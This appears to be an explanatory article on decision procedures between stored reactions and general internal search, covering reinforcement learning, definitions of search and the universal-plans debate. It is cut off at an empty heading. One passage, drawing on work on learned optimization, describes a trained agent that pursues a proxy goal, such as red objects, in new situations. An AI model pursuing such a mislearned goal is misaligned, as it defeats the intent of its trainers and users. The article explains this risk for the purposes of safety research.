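# Intermediate forms between reactive heuristics and general-purpose internal search

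## Background: policies, values, models and training

A decision procedure is the process by which a trained network, an animal or a robot gets from its situation to an action. Reactive heuristics, at one extreme, are stored responses that a situation triggers directly, as when a thermostat turns on the heating below 18 degrees. General-purpose search, at the other, works out the consequences of many possible courses of action and takes the one that best serves the system's current goal. Much behaviour falls between the two. The standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) gives the example of a chess master, who thinks through replies and counter-replies but also judges positions at a glance.

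Most of the vocabulary for these intermediate forms comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from experience which actions bring reward.

### States, rewards and values

The agent is whatever chooses the actions, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent is in some state, which is the part of the situation that bears on its choice. The agent takes an action, and the environment produces a new state and a reward, which is a single number. In the usual simplified setting, a Markov decision process, the agent sees the full state, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the action.

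A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Sutton and Barto count both a lookup table and a lengthy search process as policies. A policy specifies what an agent does in each state but not how the agent chooses its actions, so a reactive heuristic and a search can follow the same policy in every situation tested so far.

Reward can come late, so agents need some way to add it up over time. The return is the sum of future rewards, each shrunk according to its delay:

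G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. According to Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends and favours rewards that come sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so γ = 0.95 suits an agent with about 20 steps to go. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

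The value of a state, V(s), is the return an agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy. The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. Reward and value often diverge: a step that pays nothing has a high value if it leads somewhere good. For the best possible policy, the values satisfy Bellman's equation, which in an environment without chance reads

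V(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γV(s′) ]

where R(s,a) is the immediate reward and s′ is the state that action a leads to. The value of a state is therefore the best available sum of what the next step pays and what the state after it is worth.

An environment model is whatever predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Many environment models predict the reward too. Sutton and Barto call methods that plan with such predictions model-based, and methods that learn purely by trial and error model-free. (In machine learning at large, "model" often just means the trained network, hence the longer term.)

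### The two-door example

A small maze illustrates these terms. The agent starts at S and faces two doors. Door A opens into room A, which has exits C and D. Door B opens into room B, which has exits E and F. Going through a door gives no reward, each run ends at an exit, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). The layout closely follows a rat maze in Sutton and Barto, who adapted it from a 2006 article by Niv, Joel and Dayan.

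| State | Choices and rewards | Trained habit | Rough evaluator's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | door A = 0, door B = 0 | door A | none | 10 |
| A | C = 0, D = 10 | D | 4 | 10 |
| B | E = 7, F = 2 | E | 6 | 7 |

The true values are those of the best possible policy, and Bellman's equation delivers them by working backwards from the exits:

- V(A) = max(0, 10) = 10
- V(B) = max(7, 2) = 7
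- V(S) = max(0 + 10, 0 + 7) = 10

The action values at S are then 10 for door A and 7 for door B. An agent that follows the trained habit goes from S to A to D and collects the full 10. The habit also includes the right response in room B, although this agent never goes there. The rooms are worth less under a worse policy. An agent that tossed a coin at every choice would average 5 from room A and 4.5 from room B, so the two doors would have nearly equal values.

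An agent needs an environment model to choose actions using the state values V, but not using the action values Q. Suppose an agent at S knows only that room A is worth 10 and room B is worth 7. To choose a door, it also needs to know which door leads to which room. Q gives a value for each door, so the agent can pick the door with the larger value.

An evaluator is anything that scores a state, an action or a plan. The rough evaluator in the table scores both rooms too low and ranks them in the wrong order, which is the worse error for anything that chooses by comparing scores. Such errors are common in learned evaluators because a realistic problem has far more states than a network has parameters, so states have to share them. Sutton and Barto show the effect on a random walk along 1,000 numbered states, split into ten blocks of 100 with one learned value per block. The true values rise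 almost in a straight line, while the learned values form a staircase that is flat within each block and wrong for most of its states.

### The forms

Six forms of decision procedure cover the range from stored response to general search.

- A lookup policy maps a situation directly to an action and compares no alternatives when it acts, like the trained habit in the maze.
- One-step lookahead predicts the result of each available action, scores the results and takes the best.
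- A stored prediction is a learned summary of long-run consequences, which the agent consults without simulating any steps.
- Fixed-depth lookahead scores sequences of actions up to a set horizon, the number of future steps it takes into account before relying on an evaluator, and takes the first action of the best sequence.
- A domain-specific planner builds and revises multi-step plans, but only for one kind of task and a built-in goal.
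- Retargetable search is a planning procedure that takes the goal as an input and works for a broad class of goals, including new ones.

A stored prediction can reflect consequences hundreds of steps away, well beyond a short lookahead, and still need less computation at the moment of choice, because most of the computation happened during training. Computation done in advance like this is called amortised, and it means these forms don't quite fall into a single order from simple to sophisticated.

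### How training changes a network

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The training loss measures how badly the network does on its training task, for instance by the average squared error of its answers. When the aim is reward, the loss can be the negative of the expected return, so a lower loss means more reward.

One run of the network from input to output is a forward pass. After it, a backward pass computes how a slight change in each weight would alter the loss. Those figures together form the gradient, and gradient descent moves all the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

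w ← w − α∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and α for the step size. The steps are small because, as Sutton and Barto explain, correcting each example completely would upset the balance between errors on different examples. Under suitable conditions, gradient descent is guaranteed to converge to a local optimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves. A very different setting might do far better, but gradient descent provides no direct way to tell.

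The rough evaluator shows how a gradual fall in loss can produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose it stores a separate number for each room, every visit to room A yields a return of 10, and each update closes a tenth of the gap. The score for A then rises from 4 to 4.6, 5.14, 5.63 and 6.06, while the squared error falls with each update, from 36 to about 15.5. If B's score stays at 6, the evaluator ranks the rooms wrongly through the first three updates and correctly from the fourth, when an agent that chooses the higher-scoring room would switch from B to A.

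The forward pass also limits what training can produce. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, a pass can perform many operations in parallel but only a limited number in series. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) put upper bounds on the longest chain of elementary operations in one pass of Google's Gemma 3 models. At maximum input length, the bounds were 4,490 for the smallest model they analysed and 11,662 for the largest. They also cite a result from complexity theory that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning in Markov decision processes. From this they infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

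That result concerns planning problems in general as they grow large, so small ones, such as a maze with two doors, can still be solved. Some tasks that look sequential also don't need a long chain of steps. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s. Counting along the string takes one step per digit, but a network can combine neighbouring digits in pairs, then the pairs in fours, and so on, finishing a string of 1,000 digits in about ten layers.

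Language models can also get more serial steps by writing out their reasoning. Each word they produce goes back in as input, so later passes can build on earlier ones. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the capability gains since GPT-4 to this written reasoning, and less to additional reasoning within one pass. A network that does little search in a forward pass may therefore still be part of a system that searches at length.

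### Why partial versions matter

Gradient descent changes a network in small steps that lower the loss, so a complex mechanism is easier to reach if its partial versions already help. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* that such training can produce a network that searches only if there is a path to it through the space of possible networks along which performance improves more or less all the way. A possible obstacle, they say, is that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. For example, a model of the environment has no effect on the network's actions if no other part of the network uses it.

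The intermediate forms are possible stages on a path from reactive heuristics to general search. Training could reach general search gradually if each form is useful on its own and a few small changes away from the one before. If a form helps only when several new parts work together, the loss stays nearly flat until they do, and the transition is discontinuous. Whether these conditions hold depends partly on the training data. A curriculum, which includes easier versions of a task alongside the hard ones, can make a partly built mechanism useful earlier. Animal trainers have long done something similar with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's method of shaping, in which they reward rough approximations of a behaviour first and closer ones later.

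The question matters for AI safety because a system with internal search could pursue a goal of its own in new situations. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues call such a system an optimizer, meaning that it searches for options that score high on an objective represented inside it. Training favours an objective that does well on the training tasks, but nobody specifies that objective directly. They imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward there, so the two goals lead to different behaviour only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. An agent that had learned the second goal would navigate to the red objects as skilfully as it had navigated to doors. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to coherent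 goals of this kind, but acknowledge that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient for them. If search develops gradually, through stages that are each useful, researchers may be able to study its early versions, and the goals that come with them, in weaker systems. They would have less evidence to study if it arrived abruptly.

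## What counts as search

Almost everyone would say that a route planner searches and a thermostat does not. Definitions of search conflict for systems in between, so a claim such as "training will produce search" can be true under one definition and false under another. Five test cases show how the definitions differ.

- A thermostat turns on the heating by a fixed rule.
- A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard algorithm for finding routes. It keeps a list of partial routes and scores each by its cost so far plus an optimistic estimate of the cost still to come, such as the straight-line distance to the destination. It extends the partial route with the lowest score, and repeats this until the route it picks has reached the destination.
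- Gaussian elimination solves simultaneous equations by subtracting multiples of one from another. Given x + y = 10 and x − y = 4, subtraction leaves 2y = 6, so y = 3 and x = 7. The method never tries out a wrong answer.
- An image classifier is a network that turns a picture into a probability for each of a fixed set of labels.
- Five steps of internal gradient descent could take place within one forward pass. The network's weights stay fixed, but it adjusts some other internal numbers five times, each time moving slightly downhill on an internal measure of error, and bases its output on the result.

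### Rival definitions

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches over possible outputs, plans or strategies and scores them with an explicit objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because the search was done by the person who designed it. A* and gradient descent both qualify. A thermostat may represent its target temperature, but it has no space of options to search. Image classifiers generally do not qualify, and a table that learns a separate answer for every input never does. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a general and precise definition of an optimizer, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one.

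Other definitions are based only on behaviour. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) discusses Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system as a physical process that predictably moves some part of the world towards a small set of target states, from a wide range of starting points and despite disturbances. A thermostat together with its room fits this well. But when applied to the inside of a network, the definition also fits an image classifier, which takes in a wide variety of noisy pictures and narrows each one down, layer by layer, to a single label. This isn't the kind of optimisation that worries people.

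*Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski's response to Hubinger and colleagues, divides optimisation into selection and control. A selection process can try any option in some space and get feedback on each, and only its final output matters. A control process gets one run. A heat-seeking missile, for example, cannot fly several paths and keep the best, and each correction affects which later ones are possible. Thermostats and plants are controllers too. Demski thinks a controller could be powerful and badly misaligned without doing any selection inside, so a definition that excludes controllers may miss something important.

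Selection and control often occur together. A chess program has one game to play and every move counts, but it selects each move by searching. A search algorithm also has to control how much it computes, because evaluating each option takes time. Demski wonders whether the two terms describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system. Gradient descent counts as selection in this scheme, which is debatable because it keeps no pool of candidates and rejects none.

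By a simpler standard, a process is more search-like the more options it evaluates before returning the best one. A* may evaluate thousands of partial routes, so it ranks far above five steps of gradient descent, which evaluate only a few points. Suppose the internal measure of error is (x − 7)² and each step moves x downhill by 0.1 times the slope. Every step then closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so five steps take x from 0 to 4.7, or from 6 to 6.7. In the second case, the result is close to 7 mostly because whatever chose the starting point had already set it to 6.

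The drawback of counting candidates is that good search methods evaluate few of them. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, johnswentworth (2022) quotes Ivan Vendrov's description of search as "enumerating possible actions and evaluating their consequences" and objects that people do very little of this. Someone with a full calendar and a dozen shops in reach plans a grocery trip by finding a free hour, preferably just before going home so that the frozen food won't melt, and then picking whichever shop is nearby. They don't list complete plans. Even A* finds a route from Los Angeles to Seattle by building on routes to places along the way, such as Sacramento, rather than by generating whole routes and comparing them.

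As johnswentworth defines it, general-purpose search is any process that takes in a goal or problem from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. The definition doesn't specify how the process finds the plan, and it may be too broad. In a comment on the post, Oliver Sourbut points out that it seems to include matrix inversion, a close relative of Gaussian elimination, which Sourbut would call a powerful heuristic.

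Sourbut's alternative, illustrated in *Deliberation Everywhere*, breaks a decision into proposing candidates, promoting some over others, and acting on the outcome. A reaction is the limiting case, with only one proposal and nothing to compare it with. A thermostat reacts repeatedly, which makes it a controller. A single step of gradient descent is also a reaction because it computes exactly one update, and a run of such steps makes a controller that never compares alternatives. The single proposal at each step is good enough to make up for the lack of comparison. Natural selection compares huge numbers of variants, but its proposals are close to random, so it uses far more resources to get comparable results. Sourbut even attributes weak deliberation to climbing plants, which send out tendrils in several directions and latch on where they find support.

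Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two kinds of optimizer by when the computation happens. A direct optimizer computes a new answer for each situation, while an amortised one applies a function learned from many examples. In chess, a direct optimizer needs only the rules and a lot of computation, while an amortised player has to learn from millions of games. Many systems combine the two, using a planner with a learned policy to suggest moves and a learned value function to score the positions where the search stops. Millidge also considers nested cases. Language models can learn to fit a line to examples in their input, and may do so by running something like gradient descent internally, which would put a direct optimizer inside an amortised one.

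*Learning through Internalization* (2026) gives a formal definition of a closely related idea. Let P(h) be a slow process built around a network h, such as a tree search that consults h at every position. A different network h′ internalises that process if it is faster on every input and

|E[ℓ(h′(x), y)] − E[ℓ(P(h)(x), y)]| ≤ ε

where ℓ is the loss on input x with correct answer y, E is the average over some distribution of problems, and ε is a small tolerance. The formula compares only average losses on that distribution. The fast network may make different mistakes from the slow process, and it may fail on unusual problems that the slow process would solve.

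The table applies these definitions to the test cases. Some entries are verdicts the authors gave, and others are inferred from what they wrote.

| Standard for search | Thermostat | A* | Gaussian elimination | Image classifier | Five gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search on an explicit objective | no | yes | no | not in general | yes |
| Selection, as opposed to control | no | yes | no | no | yes |
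| Many candidates evaluated | no | yes | no | no, unless each label counts | barely |
| Goal in, plan out | no | yes | yes, read literally | no | if the objective is an input |
| Several proposals compared | no | yes | no | arguably, at the last stage | no |
| Direct, as opposed to amortised | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

Most of the disagreement is over Gaussian elimination and the five gradient steps, and it arises because the definitions serve different purposes. The explicit objective matters most to someone who fears that a network has acquired the wrong goal. Someone asking what fits into a forward pass will care about the number of evaluations, and someone hoping to give the network a different goal will care whether the goal is an input.

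*Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) tries to define search broadly enough to cover generating random options and keeping the best, gradient descent (which modifies a single option), and binary search (which starts with all the options and discards half at each round). It concludes that the resulting definition is too broad to help anyone find search in a network. Even a thermostat could count as searching over "up" and "down". The post suggests looking for smaller operations instead, and lists ten, including generating, comparing, merging and eliminating options.

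### Definitions for experiments

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The researchers could not define planning as the use of an explicit environment model, because the agent they studied, which plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, had none. To look for plans, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read information out of a network's internal activity. They then checked whether the agent dropped bad plans for better ones, and altered the plans to see whether its behaviour changed to match. The agent met all three conditions.

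Research on language models often uses a weaker notion. *What's the plan?* (2026) defines planning for a goal word, such as the rhyme at the end of a line, as a process with a forward and a backward stage. In the forward stage, the model forms a representation that helps cause the goal word later. In the backward stage, it produces intermediate words that make the goal word more likely. The researchers found evidence of such planning across 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

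*Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies a stricter test, which requires the model to use information about future words, not just contain information that a probe can detect. Researchers check for use by replacing the activity at one point in the network and seeing whether the output changes. Only Gemma-3-27B had a site at the line break where this changed the output. A model can also switch between planning and improvising within one task. By the causal criteria in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), the small model Gemma-2-2B did so on programming problems, sometimes from one word fragment to the next.

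A model could pass the rhyme tests by recalling one rhyme without comparing alternatives. In Sourbut's terms, that would be a reaction, although one that takes a later word into account. Bush and colleagues also require the agent to evaluate its plans, which brings their definition much closer to what most people mean by search.

### Several dimensions, no single ladder

The philosopher Daniel Dennett ranked four kinds of creature by how they decide what to do, from simple to sophisticated. Darwinian creatures act on inherited responses, Skinnerian creatures try things out and repeat what worked, Popperian creatures try things out in their heads first, and Gregorian creatures use thinking tools from their culture, such as words and arithmetic. A later ranking with six levels, partly inspired by Dennett's, adds imitation after trial and error and before imagination, and puts learning new ways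 to think at the top.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook orders agents differently from Dennett. A simple reflex agent responds to its current input, and a model-based reflex agent also keeps track of parts of the world it can't currently see. Goal-based agents choose actions that lead to a goal, and utility-based agents weigh how good different outcomes would be. Any of these agents can have a learning component, whereas Dennett makes learning a rung on his ladder. His ladder has no rung for having an explicit goal.

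A chess network trained to copy the moves of a tree search is hard to place on any of these ladders, because it chooses moves reactively but the moves it plays are ones that the search found.

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem separating planning from learning. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) describes two usual ways to draw the line. The first is whether an algorithm has an environment model it can query in any order, as planners do, or often has to continue from where its last action took it. The second is whether it computes a temporary solution for the current state, as planners tend to, or stores a lasting one for all states. The game-playing program AlphaZero is a planner by the first criterion, because it uses a model, and a learner by the second, because it stores a lasting solution. Moerland and colleagues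 classify such cases as model-based reinforcement learning, but more broadly they propose describing every algorithm by a list of separate choices, including how many trials it runs from a state and how deep each trial goes.

Neuroscientists have debated the same point. In *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (2020), Collins and Cockburn argue that sorting human learning into model-free and model-based systems can distort the questions researchers ask, and that the field should instead study the components of learning and decision-making.

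Five dimensions matter most for the six forms: how many candidates the procedure compares, its horizon, whether the amount of computation varies with the problem, whether it simulates consequences or looks them up, and whether the goal is an input.

| Form | Candidates compared | Horizon | Computation varies with the problem | Consequences | Goal is an input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup policy | none | none when acting | no | implicit in the response | not usually |
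| One-step lookahead | one per action | one step | only with the number of actions | simulated | if the evaluator accepts one |
| Stored prediction | usually one per action | long, set during training | only with the number of actions | stored | in some versions |
| Fixed-depth lookahead | many action sequences | a set number of steps | only with the number of actions | simulated | if the evaluator accepts one |
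| Domain-specific planner | several plans or parts of plans | up to the whole task | usually | predicted while planning | no |
| Retargetable search | depends on the problem | depends on the problem | yes | mostly simulated | yes |

The entries describe typical cases, and there are exceptions. For example, a lookup policy that takes a goal as part of its input can respond to many goals without searching. The dimensions also affect the amount of computation very differently. With four actions, a full lookahead must score 64 sequences at a depth of three and 1,024 at a depth of five, while a stored prediction needs only four scores.

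Stored predictions and fixed-depth lookahead cannot be ranked against each other, as two changes to the two-door maze show. In the original maze, the best exit behind door A was D, with a reward of 10, and the best exit behind door B was E, with a reward of 7. Suppose a rockfall blocks exit D. An agent with two-step lookahead, whose environment model includes the blockage, finds that the best reward behind door A is now 0 and takes door B. An agent that relies on action values it stored earlier still has 10 for door A and 7 for door B, so it takes door A.

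If the rocks are removed and a corridor of twenty steps separates each exit from its reward, the stored values will again be 10 and 7 after enough training, and the agent that uses them will choose correctly. The other agent looks only two steps ahead and finds no reward. It has no basis for choosing between the exits unless its evaluator reflects what lies at the end of each corridor, and such an evaluator would itself be a stored prediction.

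### Search without a search module

The term "internal search" suggests that a distinct part of the network does the searching, like a subroutine in a program. There are several reasons to doubt that current architectures would learn such a part. One is that a transformer runs each layer only once per forward pass, in a fixed order. As NicholasKees and janus point out, a network that used an evaluator several times in one pass to search would therefore need to learn a separate copy of it for each use.

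A forward pass has limited depth, so a network that used its layers for a few steps of pure tree search might well do worse than one that filled them with good heuristics. A mixture of rough evaluation, remembered patterns and partial lookahead, much of it running in parallel, probably makes better use of the layers than a single search loop. Most tasks also don't require open-ended search. The network is comparable to a grandmaster with one second to move, who hardly has time to calculate but whose years of calculation have shaped which moves come to mind.

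If this is right, search-like processing would increase gradually as networks improve, with no clear point at which search begins. It would also differ between tasks. A language model might use different internal mechanisms for chess and Go, even though the same tree search can play both. Such differences would make it harder to learn about large networks from small ones.

NicholasKees and janus also see reasons why search might be separate from other parts of the network. A search procedure that serves many goals has to receive the goal from elsewhere in the network, which implies some separation. Separate parts are also easier to improve, because a change to one is less likely to break the others.

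The argument against a module is weakest for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied, for example, passes each board through its three layers three times before every move, and its planning resembles a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Another study of a Sokoban network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), presents the network as proof that training can produce an agentic optimizer. The paper does not count transformers that fit lines to examples in their input as such proof, because fitting lines is not agentic behaviour. It identifies the network's planning process and a learned value function, but the network's preference for shorter paths is only implicit in how its plans grow. Whether such a network has the explicitly represented objective that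 Hubinger and colleagues require depends on how much of the objective has to be explicit.

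## Lookup policies

An agent's responses can be hardwired, learned, or computed from a model of its situation, actions and goals, as Geffner explains in *Computational Models of Planning* (2013). A lookup policy does not compute responses from such a model when the agent acts, although a planner may have done so beforehand.

People use the word "lookup" for three different things.

- A literal table has a separate entry for every situation, and no answer for a situation without one.
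- A compressed rule set has rules that each cover many situations. "If something is on top of the block you need, move it to the table" works for any block in any pile.
- A trained network has no separate entries. The same weights encode all its training cases, and it responds to a new situation much as it learned to respond to similar ones.

A policy network usually gives every action a score and takes the highest, which may look like a comparison of alternatives. However, the scores only reflect how strongly training has tied each action to the situation. (If they estimate future reward, the procedure is a stored prediction instead.)

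In the two-door maze, the trained habit has three entries: door A at the start, exit D in room A, and exit E in room B. If the reward at D drops from 10 to 0, the agent still goes through door A to D, because its input is the same as before. It gets nothing, although it could get 7 at E. A rule set or a network trained on the old maze would repeat this mistake until someone changed the rules or the agent learned from the missing reward.

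The agent could avoid the mistake if a sign at the start showed which exits gave a reward that day, and its table had entries for every possible sign. With four exits, there are 16 possible signs, so the table grows from 3 entries to 48. If the sign showed 20 yes-or-no facts instead of four, the table would need over three million entries. In the late 1980s, AI researchers argued about whether anyone could prepare a response for every situation in a realistic environment.

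### The debate over universal plans

In the 1980s, a typical planning program took one starting state and one goal and produced a fixed sequence of actions. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed specifying only the goal. The planner computes suitable reactions to all anticipated situations, and the agent uses the one that matches the situation it is in. One example is a robot stacking blocks while a baby wanders around and knocks them over. Before this paper, people had written the reactions of reactive robots by hand, as Rodney Brooks did for his subsumption robots. The planner uses search to produce a universal plan, but the agent can follow the plan without searching.

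Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), argued that such plans would be far too large. He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that the agent can carry out immediately, which rules out "stop and think" as an action. Suppose the agent has n on/off sensors and a on/off actuators, and a circuit of g simple logic gates implements its plan. Ginsberg counted the possible plans and the possible circuits:

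- number of plans = (2^a)^(2^n)
- number of circuits ≤ 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

Each gate is one of 16 types, and each of the 2g + a connections can start from any gate or sensor. Each circuit implements only one plan, so covering every plan requires at least as many circuits as plans, and g must therefore grow exponentially with n. For a single yes-or-no action, the formulas imply that nearly all plans need more than 30,000 gates with 20 sensors and more than 20 million with 30.

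The argument assumes that every combination of sensor readings can occur and that the readings are enough to determine the right action. It also concerns the average plan, and the plans people want might be unusually simple, though Ginsberg doubted that they are. His test case was stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Nils Nilsson had built a universal plan for it, but only by adding special sensors, including one that detected how much of the word was in place. Ginsberg also thought people respond to Schoppers's baby in ways that depend on many details. For example, they might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom.

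His conclusion was narrower than his title, which calls universal planning "an (almost) universally bad idea". He accepted that designers could prepare for all the reasonably likely situations, and that approximate plans suit tasks such as walking or playing a video game. But an agent using such a plan can't improve its choice by thinking for longer.

In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied that the counting argument would also rule out vision, because an arbitrary function of a million pixels needs an impossibly large circuit. Vision is possible because images have structure, and Chapman expected the link between perception and action to have structure too. Ginsberg had come close to this point when he noted that a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, and that his hope for planners rested partly on the world behaving predictably.

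To support the reply, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead in one day. It copies any stack of labelled blocks, and he demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 configurations. Its central circuit has 152 gates. A separate visual system tracks a few markers, which the circuit can move around the scene. To find a block it needs, Blockhead places a marker on one with the right label, then moves another marker up the pile to the top. If the two markers are not on the same block, it moves the top block to the table and checks again. It never represents the rest of the scene, so it does not distinguish between most of the 10^56 configurations.

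The count of 152 gates leaves out the visual system, which can find a block with a given label in one operation. That operation resembles Nilsson's special sensors, although most of Blockhead's visual operations would be useful for many other tasks. Blockhead also does more than map scenes to actions. Its marker positions serve as memory, so it can respond differently to the same scene. It may also move its markers many times before it moves a block, carrying out an algorithm through a series of simple reactions.

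Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, described the choice as a trade-off between time and space, since storing reactions for whole classes of situations takes memory but shortens the average response time. By the end of the exchange, Ginsberg saw some common ground in the distinction between reactive plans that cover every situation and those that store the results of earlier planning for some situations (*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*).

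Schoppers later revised the size estimate in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994), which drops the assumption that sensor readings are independent. A world of N blocks has roughly N^N states, but his universal plans for it grew only in proportion to N³. Going from 10 blocks to 20 therefore raises the number of states from 10^10 to about 10^26, while the plan becomes about eight times as large. The plans grow more slowly because they use variables, which, much like Blockhead's markers, let one rule refer to whichever block matters at the moment.

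### What the size theorems prove

Stacking blocks therefore has a compact universal plan. Complexity theorists have given a conditional answer to the question of whether every planning problem has one.

Selman (1994), in *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity*, considered universal plans that always take the shortest route to the goal. Compact plans of this kind cannot exist for all problems unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes of increasingly hard problems, collapses. A collapse would mean that the classes above some level are no harder than that level, which most complexity theorists think is false.

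Jonsson and Bäckström (1996), in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, extended the result to plans that reach the goal by any route. Their theorem concerns plans with three properties:

- The plan's size, including its working memory, grows at most polynomially with the description of the problem (like n³, say, and not like 2^n).
- The time it takes to choose each action also grows at most polynomially.
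- The plan reaches the goal from every state where the goal is reachable.

Unless the hierarchy collapses, some planning problems have no plan with all three properties, whatever polynomial limits one chooses.

*Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, 2000) gives the full proof, which turns logic puzzles into planning problems. Each puzzle asks for values of n true-or-false variables that satisfy every clause in a list, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". For each n, the paper constructs a single planning domain whose starting state can encode any puzzle of that size. Some actions set variables and others tick off satisfied clauses, and the goal is to have every clause ticked. No action can be undone, so a solution takes at most 8n³ + 2n steps. A universal plan with all three properties would then solve every puzzle of that size in polynomial time.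 These puzzles are famously hard, and an earlier theorem by Karp and Lipton shows that solving them this way would collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

The theorem holds however the plan is made, even if the designer had unlimited time or used a method that no computer could carry out. It also covers every way of writing the plan down, including Schoppers's variables and neural networks. More training therefore cannot give networks of polynomial size a perfect policy for every problem of this kind.

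Dropping any one of the three requirements changes the result. With unlimited space, a huge decision tree can store the right action for every state and still find it quickly. With unlimited time, a small agent can run a planner before each action and carry out only the first step of the plan. The planner has to find shortest plans, though, or the agent may never reach the goal. Jonsson and colleagues give an example in which each new plan flips an irrelevant switch before achieving the goal. The agent flips the switch, replans, flips it back, and repeats this forever.

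The third option is to accept a policy that sometimes fails. The theorem does not establish how often a compact policy would have to fail. It also allows compact, perfect plans for many particular problems, such as stacking blocks. Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson explain in *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations* that a reactive plan represents a large set of ordinary plans, one for each state from which the goal is reachable. A small representation is possible when those plans have a lot in common.

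A guarantee of reaching the goal can also be weak. In a domain where every action is reversible, an agent that acts at random has a tiny policy and will almost surely reach the goal eventually. But with ten on/off facts, the general bound that Jonsson and colleagues use for the expected number of steps is over 500 million.

Liberatore proves a similar limit for Markov decision processes (MDPs) in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, some MDPs have policies that no polynomial-size representation can express.

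### Compiling search into a policy

An agent can also build a lookup policy gradually, by searching and storing what it finds. Soar, an AI architecture that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s, does this through chunking. Soar acts on if-then rules. When its rules don't settle what to do, it searches for an answer, traces which facts the answer depended on, and makes a new rule with those facts as conditions. The next time the same facts hold, the rule fires and Soar doesn't need to search.

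In the two-door maze, a Soar agent without a rule for the first choice could look ahead, compare 10 with 7, and store a rule for choosing door A. If the reward at D later drops to 0, the agent's choice depends on the rule's conditions. If the search looked up the rewards as current facts, the rule applies only while the reward is 10 at D and 7 at E, so an agent that knows about the change will search again. If the rewards were built into the agent's other rules, the new rule won't include them as conditions, and the agent will still choose door A.

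Planning researchers have also compiled search all at once. *From Hybrid Systems to Universal Plans via Domain Compilation* (2004) converts the problem of planning up to n steps ahead into a large logical formula, then rewrites the formula so that a single pass through it yields an optimal plan of that length. The computation for each decision is proportional to the size of the rewritten formula, which can be enormous.

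Neural networks can learn to imitate a search. In expert iteration, which Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber introduced in 2017 for the board game Hex, a network suggests promising moves to a tree search. The search examines them and usually finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices, and the next round of search starts from the improved network. AlphaZero learned chess and Go in a similar way. If π(a) is the share of its effort that the search gave to move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gives that move, the imitation loss is

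L = −Σ π(a) log p(a)

Suppose the search splits its effort 70 to 30 between two moves, while the network gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is about 1.19 with natural logarithms. It falls smoothly to its minimum of about 0.61 as the network's probabilities approach 0.7 and 0.3.

Over many rounds, the network can reflect consequences much further ahead than any one search covers, because each search builds on what the network learned from earlier ones. Such networks can play chess well without search. But a network that learned the two-door maze from a perfect search would still go to D after the reward was gone, just like one that learned by trial and error. To correct this, the search has to run again with the new reward and the network has to train on the new answers.

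### Language models as giant lookup tables

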